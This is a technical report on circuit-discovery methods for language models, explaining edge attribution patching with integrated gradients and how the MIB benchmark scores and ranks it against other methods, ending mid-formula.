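# The MIB benchmark's finding that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients localizes circuits best

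## Circuits and how their edges are scored

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is a method for finding which parts of a language model carry out a given task. Mueller, Arad, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared it with other such methods in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and it had the best average score. MIB also tests methods for locating a single concept inside a model. Some of these methods use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vectors as a few active features out of many. In these tests, the features did no better than the plain dimensions of the vectors.

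Both results belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers first have to find the relevant parts, but a model has far too many internal connections to inspect by hand. Methods like EAP-IG therefore score each connection by how much it matters to the task.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, turns each word or word piece of a prompt (a token) into a vector, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. These components read from a running sum, the residual stream, and add their output to it. So an attention head in layer 9 receives the embedding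 plus the outputs of the heads and MLP blocks in earlier layers.

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can separate its terms and draw the model as a graph. Each node is a component, such as an attention head or an MLP block. Each edge connects one node's output to another's input, even if they are many layers apart. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that should account for the model's behaviour on one task.

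The full graph is dense. GPT-2 small, the model that most of the early circuit work studied, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. With the embedding and the final output, that makes 158 nodes. Each head reads the residual stream separately for its query, key and value, so each earlier node has three edges into it. The query and key determine where the head looks, and the value determines what it copies. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives a total of 32,491 edges for this model. A circuit can be much smaller. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports a circuit of 68 edges for a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a later year.

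### Patching one edge

One of MIB's tasks is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership ...", and the sensible next word is "John". The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does it and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect that the second "Nick" repeats an earlier name. Others pass this on and keep a final group, the "name movers", from attending to Nick. The name movers then copy the remaining name. One edge in this circuit runs from a head that suppresses the repeated name into the query of a name mover.

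To test whether that edge matters, a researcher needs a counterfactual input: a paired prompt, changed in a controlled way. MIB's "ABC" version of the example is "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership ...". No name repeats any more, and Nick and John are equally good answers. (Wang and colleagues had their own ABC sentences, in which random names replaced all the originals.)

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the Bob prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Nick prompt, replaces one component's activation with the stored value, and measures how the output changes. To patch an edge, the researcher substitutes the stored value only in the sum that the receiving node reads, so every other node still gets the original.

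The usual output metric on IOI is the logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Nick". A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before the scores are converted to probabilities. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on their IOI sentences, which means odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) prefers this metric because anything that merely makes names more likely raises both logits and cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* that most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate an effect near a threshold and hide it elsewhere.

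The indirect effect of a node or edge is how much patching it changes the metric. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the metric on the original prompt with the patch, minus the metric without it. If the edge into the name mover matters, patching it lowers the model's confidence in John, so the effect is negative. The effect can also be positive, because some heads push against the right answer, as Wang and colleagues found.

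This number depends on the pair of prompts used. The parts of the model that detect that a name should come next do the same work on the Nick prompt and the Bob prompt, so patching them changes almost nothing, even though the model could not do the task without them. Redundancy can also make a part look less important than it is. GPT-2 small has "backup" heads that start copying the name when the regular name mover heads are disabled, which reduces the measured effect of patching each regular one. Even exact patching therefore measures what happens when one part changes and the rest stays intact, which is not enough by itself to determine which parts belong in the circuit.

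### Scoring every edge from one gradient

Exact patching takes one forward pass (one run of the model from prompt to output) for each edge. For GPT-2 small, that means 32,491 runs for one pair of prompts and more than 32 million for a thousand pairs. Larger models need more computation per run and also more runs, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all these runs with an estimate. Write zᵤ for the output of node u on the original prompt, z′ᵤ for its output on the counterfactual, and xᵥ for the input that node v reads. Since zᵤ is one term in the sum xᵥ, patching the edge from u to v adds z′ᵤ − zᵤ to xᵥ and leaves the rest of the sum alone. For a small addition, the change in the metric m is close to the addition times the slope:

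score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. The gradient ∂m/∂xᵥ is the rate at which the metric changes with v's input, accounting for everything downstream of v. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the node outputs, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives the gradient at every node's input. Each edge then takes a single dot product. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is roughly four forward passes instead of 32,491. For the larger GPT-2 XL, with a separate patch for each head at each of 100 token positions, Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times.

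Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. This favours scoring edges, because each carries one node's output. But *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP's scores with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak match (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice the true effects.

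### Where a single gradient fails

EAP can give a score of 0 to a component responsible for the entire effect of patching. Suppose a model has one activation, a, and the metric is m(a) = 4a − a². On the original prompt a = 2, and on the counterfactual a = 0, so patching lowers the metric from 4 to 0. EAP uses only the slope at the original point. The slope is 4 − 2a, which is zero at a = 2. EAP multiplies the change in activation by this slope, so the score is 0.

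Swapping the two prompts makes EAP overestimate the effect instead. The slope at a = 0 is 4 and the activation changes by 2, so EAP estimates an effect of 8, twice the true value. Syed and colleagues saw the same kind of curve when they gradually moved the activation of their worst outlier from its original value to the counterfactual one. The curve was steep at the start and then flattened, so the initial slope overestimated the effect.

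Flat spots are common in real models. An attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token hardly reacts to a small change in its query, though a large change might shift its attention to other tokens. The choice of metric can also create a flat spot. Conmy and colleagues recommended measuring how far patching moves the model's output distribution from the original (the KL divergence). With no patch in place, that distance is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and EAP scores all edges at zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using metrics such as the logit difference.

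A false zero is the more damaging of the two errors. A researcher can patch the top-ranked edges exactly and discard the ones that turn out not to matter, but nobody checks the edges near the bottom of the list. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind also studied this weakness. They found two classes of failure that make single-gradient patching miss important components, and changed the method to address both.

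### Averaging the gradient

EAP-IG takes its remedy from integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining a network's output by its inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, instead of using only the gradient at the actual input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the resulting attributions sum to the full difference in output between the two inputs. They therefore reflect changes in the output along the line even if the gradient at the actual input is near zero.

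Hanna and colleagues' version, which MIB labels EAP-IG-inputs, applies this to the embeddings of the two prompts. With Z steps, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every node's output.
2. For each k from 1 to Z, mix the embeddings, taking the counterfactual ones plus a fraction k/Z of the difference between original and counterfactual. The last mixture is the original prompt itself.
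3. Run the model forward and backward on each mixture, and record the gradient of the metric at every node's input.
4. Average the Z gradients for each node's input, and multiply by the change in the source's output, as in EAP.

As a formula, with gᵥ(k) for the gradient at v's input on the k-th mixture:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/Z) · [gᵥ(1) + gᵥ(2) + … + gᵥ(Z)]

In the toy case with Z = 5, the activation takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes at these values are 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0, which average 1.6. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives an estimated effect of 3.2 in size, compared with a true effect of 4 and EAP's estimate of 0. With Z steps the estimate is 4 − 4/Z, so twenty steps would give 3.8 and a hundred would give 3.96.

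The formula printed in MIB sums Z + 1 gradients but divides by Z, so anyone who implements the method should check the sum. If the extra point is the counterfactual itself, the toy estimate is 4.8 instead of 3.2.

EAP-IG-inputs needs Z forward and backward passes, regardless of the model's depth. Mueller, Arad and colleagues use Z = 5, as Hanna and colleagues did. This gives a coarser approximation than the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues mention for their own method. Edges can still be ranked correctly if all their scores are somewhat too small, but the ranking may be wrong if some scores shrink more than others.

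The other variant, EAP-IG-activations, comes from Marks and colleagues. It leaves the prompt unchanged and works on the activations inside the model, one layer at a time. For each layer, it sets the activations to a mixture of their counterfactual and original values, runs the rest of the model, and takes the gradient, repeating this for Z mixtures. A node cannot share a run with one it depends on, because changing the earlier node would also change the later one. The method therefore needs Z passes per layer. With Z = 5, that is 60 passes for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, compared with 5 for EAP-IG-inputs.

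The extra passes bring the estimate closer to the true effect of the patch. If one activation moves from its original to its counterfactual value while the rest of the input to the later layers stays fixed, the estimate from the averaged gradient approaches the exact effect as Z grows. EAP-IG-inputs lacks this guarantee because mixing the embeddings moves every activation in the model at once, usually along a curve, while the method multiplies the gradients from that curve by the straight-line change in one node's output. The theorem of Sundararajan and colleagues applies to the inputs being mixed, not to edges deep in the network. EAP-IG-inputs is therefore the looser approximation in theory, but it takes experiments to show whether it also finds worse circuits.

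Papers do not always specify which variant of EAP-IG they use. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) follows common usage and defines EAP-IG by interpolation between input embeddings. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend EAP-IG as the default among the thirteen algorithms in their software library. The library includes the activation variant as a separate, less tested option.

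### From ACDC to EAP-IG

The methods that led to EAP-IG began with Wang and colleagues, who traced the IOI circuit back from the output by hand, one group of heads after another. Conmy and colleagues automated that search in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the graph, removing one edge at a time by patching. It makes a removal permanent if the output distribution shifts by less than a set threshold. Because each test runs with the earlier removals in place, ACDC can detect when an edge becomes important only after another is removed, which a method that scores each edge alone cannot do. It needs a forward pass for every edge it tests.

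The gradient shortcut comes from Nanda's attribution patching, also published in 2023 and based on work begun at Anthropic. Nanda patched in the opposite direction, from the normal prompt into the altered one, and proposed the technique as a fast way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests. Syed and colleagues applied the shortcut to edges to create EAP, but took the gradient at the original prompt. They tested EAP on three tasks for which people had already found circuits by hand, and it recovered those circuits better than ACDC on two of them. This is surprising, given how poorly EAP's scores matched exact patching. Part of the explanation may be that a method can misjudge the size of most effects and still rank the right edges near the top. The comparison is also less reliable because, as Syed and colleagues note, circuits found by hand are imperfect.

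Both forms of integrated gradients followed in March 2024. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features as nodes in Pythia-70M, a very small model. In this model, a single gradient estimated most effects well but underestimated those in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Averaging gradients over ten points made those estimates much more accurate.

Hanna and colleagues tested whether better scores lead to better circuits by comparing EAP with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small on six tasks, including IOI, completing year spans and subject–verb agreement. They used each method's scores to build circuits of different sizes, then patched everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance on the task survived this patching. EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's.

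Hanna and colleagues also compared the two methods' circuits with ones that earlier work had found by direct intervention. The methods performed much more similarly on this older test, and both recovered most of the known nodes. But a circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail at the task if it lacks a few of the edges that carry information between them. Hanna and colleagues concluded that researchers comparing circuits should measure faithfulness rather than overlap.

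In that experiment, the inventors of a new method tested it themselves, mainly on one small model. MIB covers five models and many more methods, but it is not an independent check either. Hanna and Belinkov co-wrote the MIB paper, as did Mueller and Bau, who helped write *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

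## How MIB grades circuits and what it found

Researchers who propose a new way of finding circuits usually choose their own test tasks and metrics, and these choices can change the result. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* regrades a published circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing those activations to remove their contribution. Ablating edges instead of nodes changed the score greatly, and so did using average activations as replacements instead of activations from other prompts. MIB's circuit track fixes such choices in advance for every method.

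### Tasks, models and test sets

The track has four tasks. Researchers had already studied two of them at length, IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits ("The sum of 27 and 64 is:"). The third is a synthetic multiple-choice task about the colour of an object. The prompt states the colour before asking for it ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model only has to pick the right letter. The fourth, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), has easy and hard sets of multiple-choice school science questions. In the conference version of the MIB paper, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain that they added the two multiple-choice tasks because earlier work had neglected them. If everyone studies the same few tasks, methods may improve only on those.

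Four of the models are public: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is an InterpBench model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to do IOI with a circuit they specified beforehand.

MIB tests circuits only in models that can do the task, since a circuit isn't worth finding otherwise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a later competition built on MIB, gives the cutoff as 75% accuracy. Llama is included on IOI even though it gets only 71% when it may answer with any word, so the cutoff presumably refers to a more lenient score that compares only the listed answers. Eleven model-task pairs remain, counting the two ARC sets separately. Llama is tested on all five tasks, Gemma on IOI, the colour questions and easy ARC, Qwen on IOI and the colour questions, and GPT-2 small only on IOI. Arithmetic is limited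 to Llama because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits and GPT-2 small cannot add.

Each prompt has fixed counterfactuals, which partly define the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to distinguish the right name from a random name rather than from the other name in the sentence. In the conference paper, the IOI counterfactual for this track is a "flip", in which the second half of the example becomes "John offered a nail to" and the right answer changes from John to Nick. In the preprint, it is the ABC prompt with Bob, so anyone reproducing the scores should check which one the code uses.

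MIB splits its data into a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning, and public and private test sets. In IOI, each set has its own names, objects, places and sentence templates, so a circuit that only works for certain names will score badly. IOI has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 prompts in each test set, while the colour task has only 110 training prompts and 50 in each test set.

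Researchers enter the public leaderboard by uploading their circuits or edge scores, which the organisers grade on the private test set. The leaderboard shows a plain average over all pairs, and a second average taken after a sigmoid function maps each score to between 0 and 1. The second average prevents one pair with very large values from dominating.

### What faithfulness measures

To grade a circuit, MIB keeps its edges intact, patches all the others with counterfactual activations, and measures the logit difference m between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual. Faithfulness places this value on a scale between the empty circuit ∅, in which every edge is patched, and the full model N:

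f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model prefers John to Nick by 3.5 logits. With the flip as the counterfactual, the fully patched model behaves as if it had read the flipped prompt. It prefers Nick by about the same amount, so m(∅) is −3.5. A circuit that prefers John by 2.1 then has a faithfulness of (2.1 + 3.5) / 7 = 0.8, and a circuit with no preference has 0.5. With the ABC prompt, m(∅) would be close to zero, and so would the faithfulness of a circuit with no preference. The same faithfulness score can therefore correspond to quite different behaviour, depending on the counterfactual.

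Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the heads that lower the right answer's score may favor John by 7 logits, which gives 10.5 / 7 = 1.5. The highest value is best if the aim is to find the parts that make the model succeed, but a value of 1 is best if the aim is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier papers used the word "faithfulness" for both aims, sometimes within a single study, and they defined a separate metric for each.

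### Grading a method at many sizes

Both metrics grade a method by a series of circuits of different sizes, because the choice of one size could favour one method over another. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. If k is the share of edges and Cₖ the circuit of that size, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

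CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. MIB approximates both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines.

Take a method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0, 1.5 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.5 and 1. The average height is 0.75 over the first half and 1.25 over the second, so CPR is 0.375 + 0.625 = 1.0. This is the same CPR that a perfect copy of the model would get at every size. The distances from 1 are 1, 0.5 and 0, so CMD is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, which is poor. The overshoot in the middle makes up for the empty start in CPR and counts as a further error in CMD. (The exact area between these lines and 1 is only a third, because the curve crosses 1 between two measurements, but the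 trapezoidal rule uses only the measured distances.)

One set of edge scores also yields two series of circuits, one for each metric. For CPR, one ranks the edges by signed score, starting with those whose patching lowers the task metric most, because an edge that works against the right answer would reduce the area. For CMD, one ranks them by magnitude, because a circuit that copies the model's behavior needs the harmful edges too. A method that gets the sizes of effects right but some of the signs wrong can therefore do well on CMD and badly on CPR.

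Methods that select whole nodes, or single dimensions of a node's output, need a size on the same scale. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a fraction of its dimensions as the same fraction of those edges:

|C| = Σ |Nᵤ ∩ N_C| / |Nᵤ|

The sum runs over the edges (u, v) in the circuit, Nᵤ is the set of dimensions in node u's output, and N_C is the set of dimensions in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the model gives the share k. Early nodes have many outgoing edges, so including a whole one adds a lot to k. In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: 37 into each of the 11 later layers, one into the MLP block of its own layer and one into the final output. That is 1.3% of the total, so a circuit limited to 1% of the edges cannot include any such head as a whole node.

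### What the area rewards

Random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25, which is what a method would score if its circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to half the edges. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so the curve would rise from 0 to 1 over the second half, and the triangle below it would have an area of 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25. The same curve would have a CMD of 0.75, and random circuits have CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75 on the 11 pairs. Plain EAP's CPR of 0.26 for Qwen on IOI is therefore close to the score of random circuits.

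Large circuits dominate both metrics. The trapezoidal rule gives a weight of 0.40 to the circuit with half the edges, 0.20 to the one with 20%, and 0.25 to the full model, which is the same for every method. The seven circuits with 10% of the edges or less share the remaining 0.15. If one method reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 1% of the edges and another needs 10%, that difference adds less than 0.07 to the first method's CPR.

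People mostly want circuits that are small enough to read. The 68-edge circuit that Conmy and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has about 0.2% of the model's edges, and circuits of that size or smaller have a combined weight of 0.0025 in the score. The 20% and 50% circuits, which account for most of the score, have roughly 6,500 and 16,000 edges in the same model. So MIB mainly measures how well a method ranks the top half of the edges. A researcher who needs a short list of edges should look at the faithfulness curve at the relevant size instead of the score.

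### The competing methods

Besides EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG, Mueller and colleagues tested exact patching of every edge, which was too slow for the larger models. They also ran attribution patching on whole nodes, with and without integrated gradients.

Information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita, includes an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the vector that the receiver reads, so it requires no intervention. Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), by Li and Janson, learns a mask over all edges at once. Training pushes the mask to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. UGS needs too much memory for the larger models.

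Mueller and colleagues also varied what replaces an activation when EAP scores an edge. The usual replacement is the activation from the counterfactual prompt. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over many prompts, and optimal ablation uses a constant vector trained to reduce task performance as little as possible.

### The ranking

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both CPR and CMD, and that EAP-IG-activations, EAP and UGS remain competitive. The means in the table are plain averages calculated for this report from the published scores for the 11 pairs. The last column gives the separate score on the InterpBench model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

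| Method | Mean CPR (higher is better) | Mean CMD (0 is best) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.068 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.095 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.075 | 0.73 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | about 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

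EAP-IG-inputs has a higher CPR than plain EAP on all 11 pairs, and its lead is large. Gemma on IOI raises the average, with 3.20 against 1.29, but without that pair the means are still 1.40 and 0.89. A CPR of 3.20 also shows how far the metric is from measuring how closely a circuit resembles the model. The full model contributes a fixed 0.25 to that score, so the smaller circuits must have a weighted average faithfulness of almost 4.

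On CMD, where lower is better, EAP-IG-inputs leads EAP only slightly, and only because of Qwen on IOI, where it scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. Without that model-task pair, EAP would be marginally ahead, with a mean of 0.068 against 0.073. Across all the pairs, EAP-IG-inputs is better than EAP on four, worse on three and level on four. EAP-IG-activations falls behind only because of Llama on the two ARC sets, and it has the lowest mean of the three methods on the other nine pairs.

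Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the components that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. The extra passes of EAP-IG-inputs are clearly worth running to find those components on these tasks. The original results give little reason to prefer EAP-IG-inputs to plain EAP for explaining the whole algorithm, except to guard against failures like the one on Qwen.

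The replacement value affects CMD more than the choice between these methods does. EAP with counterfactual activations does much better than EAP with mean ablation, and optimal ablation scores about the same as mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because MIB grades every circuit with counterfactual patching, which favors methods that score edges the same way. They add that a counterfactual prompt isolates the distinction the task is about more precisely than an average does.

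Information flow routes has a mean CMD of 0.61, better than random circuits overall but worse than random for Gemma and Llama on IOI. UGS has a CMD of 0.03 on IOI for both GPT-2 small and Qwen, about as good as EAP-IG-inputs, but its 0.20 on Qwen's colour questions is worse than EAP-IG-inputs' 0.08. UGS is less competitive on CPR, which is unsurprising because it is trained to preserve the model's behaviour, and a circuit that outperforms the model departs from it.

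### Where other methods win

Node-level methods do poorly on average, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the many edges that each node adds to a circuit. But on the colour questions, node attribution patching with integrated gradients has the highest CPR for Llama, 1.87 against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs, and a narrow lead for Gemma. Even without integrated gradients, node attribution patching reaches 1.69 for Llama. The extra edges cannot explain this result. It may be partly chance, since each test set for this task has only 50 prompts, although two models show the same pattern. On CMD, the node method is well behind for Llama, at 0.33 against 0.14.

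Exact edge patching scores best on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.30 against 1.85 and a CMD of 0.02. This is expected, since it measures effects that the other methods only estimate. On Qwen, however, it scores worse than EAP-IG-inputs on both tasks, and its CMD of 0.49 on IOI is far worse than EAP's 0.15. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that they ran exact patching on fewer prompts because it is so slow, which would make its scores noisier. The second is that the effect of ablating a single edge may not reliably predict the effect of ablating thousands at once.

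For example, suppose two edges carry the values a and b, both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the metric is m = a + b − ab. Patching either edge alone leaves m at 1, so exact patching gives each edge a score of 0. But patching both drops m to 0, so a circuit built from the top of this ranking may leave out both edges and fail.

EAP and EAP-IG-activations also give both edges 0, because the slope of m with respect to a is 1 − b, and b stays at 1. EAP-IG-inputs mixes the embeddings, which moves a and b together. If both pass through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Both edges then get a score with the average magnitude, 0.4, and can enter the circuit. A less accurate estimate of each edge's individual effect can therefore produce a better circuit. This might be one reason EAP-IG-inputs beats the activation variant on CPR, though Mueller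 and colleagues do not test it. They note that UGS, which considers many edges together, is not the top performer, so interactions between edges cannot explain the whole ranking.

### The test against a known circuit

CPR and CMD have no fixed best or worst value for a real model, and nobody knows which edges belong in its circuits. The InterpBench model avoids both problems because its circuit is known, so Mueller and colleagues can check whether a method ranks the circuit's edges above the rest. They measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it.

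EAP-IG-activations scores highest, at 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.71, level with information flow routes and slightly below plain EAP at 0.73. UGS and EAP with mean or optimal ablation also score higher than EAP-IG-inputs. Exact patching scores only 0.28, so it tends to rank the circuit's edges below edges outside the circuit.

The gap between 0.71 and 0.73 probably means little, since random scores, which should average 0.5, came out at 0.44. The ten-point gap between the two forms of EAP-IG is harder to dismiss. But the test covers only one model with one circuit deliberately trained into it, and real models may spread a task over more edges and more backups. The result is a reason to run both variants when the aim is to list the edges involved, but it is too narrow to overturn the ranking on the other 11 pairs.

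Comparison with the known circuit also tests completeness, which the other scores do not measure. A circuit is complete if it includes every component that plays a causal part in the task. A faithful circuit can be incomplete. For example, a circuit for IOI could match the full model without containing any of the backup heads. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automated completeness score for the four public models. Some researchers ablate the circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. But removing only part of a circuit often ruins performance, so the rest of the model may fail even if the circuit is incomplete.

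## Whether the ranking holds under other edge choices, new data and newer methods

The inventor of EAP-IG-inputs helped to write the benchmark in which it came first, so an independent check is useful. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026), neither of whom worked on MIB, reran the method with MIB's evaluator on the six model-task pairs that do not involve Llama. All six CPRs came within 5% of the originals. On IOI, for example, they got 1.83 for GPT-2 small and 3.29 for Gemma, where Mueller and colleagues had 1.85 and 3.20. Because they used the same evaluator, the rerun does not test the metrics themselves.

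They also reran plain EAP, and two of its scores changed a lot. EAP-IG-inputs still has the higher CPR on all six pairs, but its lead on easy ARC in Gemma shrinks from 0.45 to 0.16. On IOI in Qwen, EAP's CMD drops from 0.15 to 0.04. The original 0.15 had given EAP-IG-inputs its small lead on CMD. In the rerun, the two methods' mean CMDs are 0.049 and 0.052, and each method does better on three pairs. The evidence for choosing EAP-IG-inputs over EAP is therefore its higher CPR.

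### From edge scores to a circuit

Every result also depends on edge selection, the step that turns a list of edge scores into a connected circuit. MIB uses a greedy search that works backwards from the output, adding the top-ranked edges that lead into components already in the circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and tried three changes to edge selection.

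The most ambitious change replaces greedy search with integer linear programming. A solver marks every edge as in or out to find the connected circuit of at most k edges with the highest total score. If a high-scoring edge early in the model can reach the output only through a low-scoring one, greedy search may never add the low-scoring edge and so never reach the high-scoring one. The solver can include both because it optimizes the total score of the circuit.

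The other two changes deal with the signs of the scores. A positive score means the edge helps the right answer. When Nikankin and colleagues scored the edges on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% of those in Qwen on the colour questions were positive in some samples and negative in others.

Bootstrapping is meant to remove such edges. It draws ten new training sets from the original one, with replacement, and scores every edge on each. An edge stays only if a 95% confidence interval around its mean score lies wholly on one side of a threshold:

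μ ± 1.96 · σ / √10

Here μ is the mean of the edge's ten scores and σ is their standard deviation. Since σ is measured across bootstrap sets, it already estimates the score's uncertainty. Dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be, so the filter is laxer than a real 95% interval would make it.

The positive-negative ratio method is meant for CMD, where ranking edges by magnitude may fill a circuit with harmful ones. This method reserves a share of the circuit, say 60%, for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by magnitude. The best share differs between models and tasks, so it has to be tuned for each pair.

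These ways of choosing edges change most scores only slightly. On the public test sets, integer programming with bootstrapping changes CPR by 3% or less on five of the six model-task pairs, and some of those changes are decreases. On the sixth, Qwen on IOI, CPR rises from 2.27 to 2.51. Integer programming with a positive-negative ratio gives a slightly better CMD than greedy search on four pairs and a worse one on two.

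On the validation sets, bootstrapping alone improves CPR on all six pairs, while integer programming alone lowers it on four. But bootstrapping can make CMD much worse. For Qwen on IOI, it raises CMD from 0.025 to 0.28, perhaps because the filter discards edges needed to reproduce the model's behavior faithfully.

The solver found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues therefore suspect that EAP-IG scores do not accurately reflect the edges' true importance. More accurate scores might not be enough to fix this, because the solver maximises the sum of the edge scores, and when edges can compensate for each other, their combined effect is not the sum of their individual effects.

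### Two different baselines

The greedy baseline in these experiments has puzzlingly high CPRs on IOI: 2.49 for GPT-2 small, 2.27 for Qwen and 5.62 for Gemma. Mueller and colleagues published 1.85, 1.63 and 3.20 for what should be the same method, and Zhang and Wang's rerun agrees with those lower figures. The higher figures come from a team of seven, four of whom also wrote MIB, and the team built on MIB's code. The two baselines differ by far more than the team gained from better edge selection.

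The competition's organisers also graded the team's entry. Arad and colleagues report CPRs of 1.89, 1.71 and 3.01 on the same three pairs, close to MIB's baseline, whereas the team reported 2.51, 2.51 and 5.45 in its own paper. The gap suggests a difference in evaluation rather than in the circuits, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the organisers used the private test sets and the team's entry combined all three changes.

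Nobody has isolated the cause, but one candidate is the IOI counterfactual, which differs between the two versions of the MIB paper. If a circuit has the same logit difference either way, a faithfulness of f with the flipped prompt becomes about 2f − 1 with the ABC prompt, because the fully patched model then has no preference rather than the opposite preference. A CPR of c would also become about 2c − 1, so MIB's scores would become 2.70, 2.26 and 5.40, not far from 2.49, 2.27 and 5.62.

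The same switch should double the CMDs, which roughly matches the results for Qwen and Gemma but not GPT-2 small. It also cannot explain the results on easy ARC, where the greedy baseline has a CPR of 1.91 for Gemma, compared with 1.53 in MIB. For now, a new method can only be safely compared with a baseline from the same run.

### Newer ways of scoring edges

Two other teams in the competition changed the edge scores. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. A hybrid, which averages all four sets of scores, did best overall.

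Brunello and colleagues' method, Isolating Path Effects, scores whole paths from the embedding to the output. It removes the contribution of a single path, while ordinary edge patching affects every path that runs through the edge. The method did well on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen its circuits were little better than random ones.

Zhang and Wang propose correcting EAP's estimate with the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for changes in the slope:

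estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

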